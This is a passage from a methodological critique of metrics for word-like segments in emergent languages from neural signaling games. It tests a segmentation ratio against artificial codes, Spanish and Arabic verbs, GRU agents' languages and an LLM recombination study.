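- Interleaved codes use the same units but alternate their characters, as in "ahxbiycjz".
- Mixed codes interleave some parts of the units according to a random scheme.
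- Variable-length codes are concatenative, but the units differ in length (the whole message does not).
- Fused codes give one unit to each combination of two attributes.
- Random codes give each object an arbitrary string, as a holistic language would.

The table shows their average scores. The last column gives the number of passes through the data that a new receiver needed to reach 99% accuracy.

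| Code | Character score | Ratio, entropy method | Ratio, byte-pair encoding (96 units) | Ratio, byte-pair encoding (full) | Topographic similarity | Passes to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenative | 0.076 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 4.9 |
| Mixed | 0.076 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.9 |
| Interleaved | 0.076 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| Variable-length | 0.085 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 10 |
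| Fused | 0.126 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 29 |
| Random | 0.001 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 0.00 | over 100 |

The first three codes have the same character score because interleaving only rearranges the characters. All three are perfectly compositional, but the ratio is high where units are uninterrupted and below 1 where they are interleaved.

The random codes do not fit this pattern. With the entropy method, they score higher than the mixed and variable-length codes, which do have units. With byte-pair encoding and 96 units, they score higher than all the other codes. At full compression, every structured code scores below 1, and only the random codes meet that threshold.

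This happens because the ratio divides by the character score, which is only about 0.001 in a random code, where characters carry almost no information about any attribute. Some segments, which are rarer than characters, match an attribute slightly better by luck. If that raises the score to 0.02, the ratio is 20, even though 0.02 is still close to zero. In the concatenative codes, a ratio of 7.8 corresponds to a segment score of about 0.6. Reporting the two scores side by side would have shown the difference.

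Gilberti and colleagues give the same explanation and advise against reading much into the size of the ratio. They consider a random language unlikely to be mistaken for a segmented one, because random codes also have a topographic similarity of zero. That is reasonable for a fully random code, but less reassuring for a partly regular language, such as one where a few characters express the attributes and the rest are arbitrary. Such a language would have a topographic similarity above zero, and chance could still inflate its ratio.

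### What the entropy method does with random messages

The same tests provide a control that the boundary experiments of 2022 to 2024 lacked. The entropy method placed an average of 1.6 boundaries per message in random messages, which have none, and 2.8 in the concatenative codes, which have two. The mere fact that this method finds boundaries in a language is therefore little evidence that they exist.

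Gilberti and colleagues had hoped to measure how concatenative a language is by its number of segments, with fewer segments meaning more uninterrupted units. The entropy method would have ranked random codes as the most concatenative, so they used byte-pair encoding instead. With 96 units, it cut concatenative messages into 3.2 segments (close to the correct three), interleaved messages into 4.7 and random ones into 5.0.

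They also applied the third criterion of Ueda's group, which requires higher topographic similarity over segments than over characters. A perfectly concatenative code failed it, with 0.36 over segments and 0.61 over characters. With the correct boundaries, similarity over segments would have been 1, because the number of segments in which two messages differ would equal the number of attributes in which the objects differ. In this case, then, the misplaced boundaries caused the failure, not the criterion. If the algorithm misplaces boundaries this badly in an ideal language, the emergent languages that failed the criterion in 2023 and 2024 may have failed for the same reason.

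Gilberti and colleagues replace the criterion with their ratio, find that emergent languages pass, and draw the stronger conclusion that these languages do follow Harris's articulation scheme. But random codes also pass, with a ratio of 3.4, so passing doesn't show that a language follows the scheme.

A new receiver learned interleaved codes as quickly as concatenative ones, so uninterrupted units seem to be no easier for recurrent networks of this type to learn. In a separate experiment, Gilberti and colleagues reset the receiver every 100 passes, which should favour languages that are easy to learn, but the resulting languages were no more concatenative than the others. Every method that cuts messages into uninterrupted runs, including CSAR, therefore assumes a form of word that the agents have no evident reason to use.

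### Spanish and Arabic verbs

Segmentation methods can also be checked on human languages. Gilberti and colleagues drew 50 samples each from tables of Spanish and Arabic verb forms, treating every form as a message about a root, a tense and a person. Spanish mostly adds endings to a stem, while Arabic usually inserts vowels between the consonants of a root. For example, *kataba* ("he wrote") and *yaktubu* ("he writes") share k, t and b but no long uninterrupted string.

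The entropy method gave a ratio above 1 for 76% of the Spanish samples and 8% of the Arabic samples. Byte-pair encoding did so for 74% of the Spanish samples and none of the Arabic samples. Both languages have morphemes, so a ratio below 1 is not evidence that a language lacks them. Auxiliary verbs before the main verb may explain some of the Spanish failures.

Alphabet size may also contribute to the difference. Spanish and Arabic have many more letters than the artificial codes, and a rare consonant can be a good clue to the root. That would raise the score for characters and leave less room for segments to improve it. Repeating the test with the verbs mapped onto eight characters would show how much of the difference comes from word structure.

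### The agents' languages

For the main experiment, Gilberti and colleagues trained agents on the reconstruction game with an alphabet of eight characters. One setting had three attributes with 16 values each, and the other three settings imitated verbs with 42 roots. They trained eight pairs of agents per setting and counted a language as successful if the agents reached 90% accuracy. All the agents were GRUs, because transformers did not learn the game well enough.

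The paper describes messages "of up to" nine characters but never mentions an end marker. All the printed messages have exactly nine characters, and an appendix refers to a consistent message length. The messages almost certainly had a fixed length, so the experiment does not test whether variable length helps agents form words.

In half of the runs, the agents also had an "articulation pressure", a penalty for certain neighbouring characters. The averages were as follows:

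| Attributes | Articulation pressure | Character score | Ratio, entropy method | Ratio, byte-pair encoding (96 units) | Segments per message, byte-pair encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 × 16 | no | 0.21 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 | yes | 0.20 | 6.0 | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| 42 × 2 × 3 | no | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.23 | 3.3 |
| 42 × 2 × 3 | yes | 0.51 | 1.4 | 1.56 | 2.3 |
| 42 × 2 × 2 × 2 | no | 0.66 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
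| 42 × 2 × 2 × 2 | yes | 0.32 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 42 × 6 | no | 0.58 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 42 × 6 | yes | 0.65 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Byte-pair encoding gives an average ratio above 1 in every row, so Gilberti and colleagues conclude that the languages have meaningful segments of several characters, "confirming that double articulation is achieved".

Some of these numbers conflict with the published formula. Under that formula, no score can exceed 1, so a language whose characters score 0.66 cannot have a ratio above about 1.5. The same row reports ratios of 7.2 and 11.9, and the spread between runs is too small to explain the difference. The fused artificial codes also exceed the limit, since 0.126 × 9.7 is 1.22. Either the program calculates something slightly different from the formula, or the tables contain errors. Some of the spreads also recur unchanged in other rows, which looks like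 a copying mistake.

The setting with 16 × 16 × 16 objects is the easiest to compare with the random codes. Single characters score 0.21 in this setting, so the denominator is not close to zero and chance cannot inflate the ratio much. A ratio of 1.25 corresponds to a segment score of about 0.27, far above the 0.01 or so of the random codes but far below the 0.6 of the concatenative ones. With eight languages and a reported spread of 0.36, this small gain over single characters is not clearly different from no gain. The gain practically disappears with articulation pressure.

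The verb-like settings need a different control. The random codes' character score of 0.001 is about what one would expect by chance from 4,096 objects with three attributes of 16 values, because a character matches each attribute about equally well by luck and subtracting the runner-up removes most of this. The 42 × 2 × 3 setting has only 252 objects, six for each root. With so few messages per root, a character's count will differ between roots by chance, and the attributes with two or three values match too weakly by chance for the subtraction to cancel this.

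By a rough calculation, random nine-character messages about these 252 objects would have a character score of about 0.24 instead of 0.001. A typical segment in a vocabulary of 96 would occur in about nine messages and score about 0.37 by chance. The ratio for random messages would therefore be about 1.5. The agents' languages averaged 1.23 without articulation pressure and 1.56 with it.

These languages are not random, since their characters score about 0.5 and their topographic similarity is above zero. But the ratio itself is not evidence that their segments mean more than arbitrary strings would. As with CSAR, randomly reassigning the messages to the objects would show how much of the result is due to chance.

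### Repeated "e" and recurring "bebe"

Gilberti and colleagues print five messages from a language in the 42 × 6 setting, all for objects with the value 2 on the smaller attribute. The messages, which include "eedhedhee", "eedeedeeh" and "eeedeeebe", each contain between five and seven copies of "e", scattered throughout. If the receiver uses the number of copies, the unit of meaning is a quantity rather than a string, and no method that cuts messages into runs of characters will find it. Counting single characters would detect it, which may be one reason the character scores in these settings are so high.

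The other example comes from a 42 × 2 × 3 language with articulation pressure. All six messages for root 10 contain "bebe", as in "hehgbebeb" and "ebcbgbebe", and Gilberti and colleagues read "bebe" as a unit that means this root. But they print no messages for other roots, so readers cannot check whether "bebe" appears there too. They also acknowledge that inspecting messages does not prove that the receiver uses such patterns. One could test this by replacing "bebe" with another string and checking whether the receiver still names root 10.

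### Does a rule about neighbouring characters create words?

Spoken languages forbid some sequences of sounds. Hawaiian, for example, has no consonant clusters. Gilberti and colleagues wondered whether such restrictions encourage speakers to build messages from uninterrupted units. They numbered the characters and penalised the agents whenever two even or two odd characters stood next to each other:

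penalty = 10 × (number of neighbouring pairs that are both even or both odd).

Agents with this penalty largely followed the rule, so their messages alternated between the two groups. Byte-pair encoding then cut the messages into fewer segments, 3.5 instead of 3.8 in the 16 × 16 × 16 setting (*p* ≈ 0.009) and 2.3 instead of 3.3 in the 42 × 2 × 3 setting (*p* ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷). Gilberti and colleagues interpret this as a strong pressure towards concatenative languages and suggest it may help explain why such word-building is so common in human languages.

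The tests show that the number of segments fell but not why. Among their study's limitations, Gilberti and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that alternating messages are easier to compress because fewer of them are possible. There are 8⁹, or about 134 million, strings of nine characters, but only 2 × 4⁹, or about 524,000, that alternate. A random string therefore carries 27 bits without the rule and 19 bits with it. A segment from a vocabulary of 96 carries at most 6.6 bits, so random messages need at least 4.1 segments on average without the rule and only 2.9 with it. The number of segments could therefore fall in a similar way even if the messages contained no words.

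The ratios fit this explanation better than the original one. If the rule had created words, segments should have become more meaningful. But in the 42 × 2 × 3 setting, only three of the seven successful languages with articulation pressure had a ratio above 1. Gilberti and colleagues suggest that the rule may have made segmentation harder, or that some languages look concatenative only because of the regular alternation. Running byte-pair encoding on random alternating messages would show how much of the fall is due to the rule itself.

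### Fused attributes or missing ones

The agents may also fuse attributes, as Spanish does with the ending "-amos", which expresses first person, plural and present tense at once. To look for fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treat two attributes as one, so that two grammatical attributes with 2 and 3 values become a single attribute with 6. They recalculate topographic similarity for every pair and subtract the ordinary value from the highest result. A positive difference means the language looks more regular when two attributes count as one.

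The artificial codes gave the expected results, with a difference of +0.18 for fused codes and −0.24 for concatenative ones. For the agents' languages without articulation pressure, the difference averaged −0.04 for 16 × 16 × 16, −0.01 for 42 × 2 × 3 and +0.04 for 42 × 2 × 2 × 2. In six of the eight 42 × 2 × 3 languages, the best pair to join was the two grammatical attributes rather than the root and one of them. Similarly, endings that combine tense and person are common in human languages, while forms such as "went", which combines a root with a tense, are rare.

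Gilberti and colleagues suggest that the number of extra words needed to fuse attributes explains this. Expressing two attributes with 2 and 3 values takes five words if they are separate and six if they are fused. Fusing a root attribute of 42 values with one of 3 values would increase the number of words from 45 to 126.

However, the measure cannot distinguish fused attributes from attributes that the agents fail to express. Suppose a language in the 42 × 2 × 3 setting has an arbitrary name for each root and leaves out the grammar. Two messages then differ only if the roots differ, and every grammatical difference between the objects weakens the correlation. Joining the two grammatical attributes leaves one such source of error instead of two. By a rough calculation, topographic similarity would rise from about 0.15 to 0.30, a larger increase than the average in any of the agents' settings.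 The two grammatical attributes would also be the best pair to join, although the language expresses neither.

The agents seem to have neglected the grammar. In the verb-like settings, the root made up 90% of the accuracy that training rewarded. For root 10, the six combinations of grammatical values share only three different messages. When the middle attribute has its second value, all three values of the last attribute get "ebcbgbebe", so no receiver could tell them apart. Measuring accuracy separately for each attribute would show how common this is.

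### Testing segments by recombining them

Researchers can also test proposed units by building new messages from them. If "pa" means red and "mu" means circle, an agent that has never received "pamu" should still take it to mean a red circle. A wrong segmentation would produce wrong messages, so the test is hard to pass by chance.

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) used this test on large language model agents. One agent observes the symptoms of a fictional alien and the other knows the treatments, and every character they send uses up time. Between rounds, they can discuss their code at any length. Under time pressure, some pairs replaced English with codes such as "@L12gA", which describes a gentle tone sounded for 12 seconds near all six faces of the alien, starting from the left.

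Another language model then divided each pair's codes into recurring parts and listed the combinations that the pair had never used. For example, if "1" means left, "f" means face and "c" means corner, and the agents have used "1f" but not "1c", then "1c" is a new combination. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked one agent to express the new meaning and the other to decode the message, with familiar combinations as controls. They sampled 45 runs for each of three models and found that pairs were more likely to have reusable parts when time was short.

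Agents backed by each of the three models produced and understood some of the new forms. They rarely used the right parts in the wrong order, so order seems to be part of the code. Many errors on familiar combinations came from codes that did not fit the inferred pattern.

The result is weak evidence about agents that start from nothing. These models could already use English and agree on their codes in plain words, so they could have designed reusable parts deliberately. Performance above zero is also a modest standard. The test would be easy to apply to signaling games, where researchers could join segments into messages the sender has never produced and measure how often the receiver rebuilds the predicted object. Random codes would be a good control there too, since their segments should fail when recombined.
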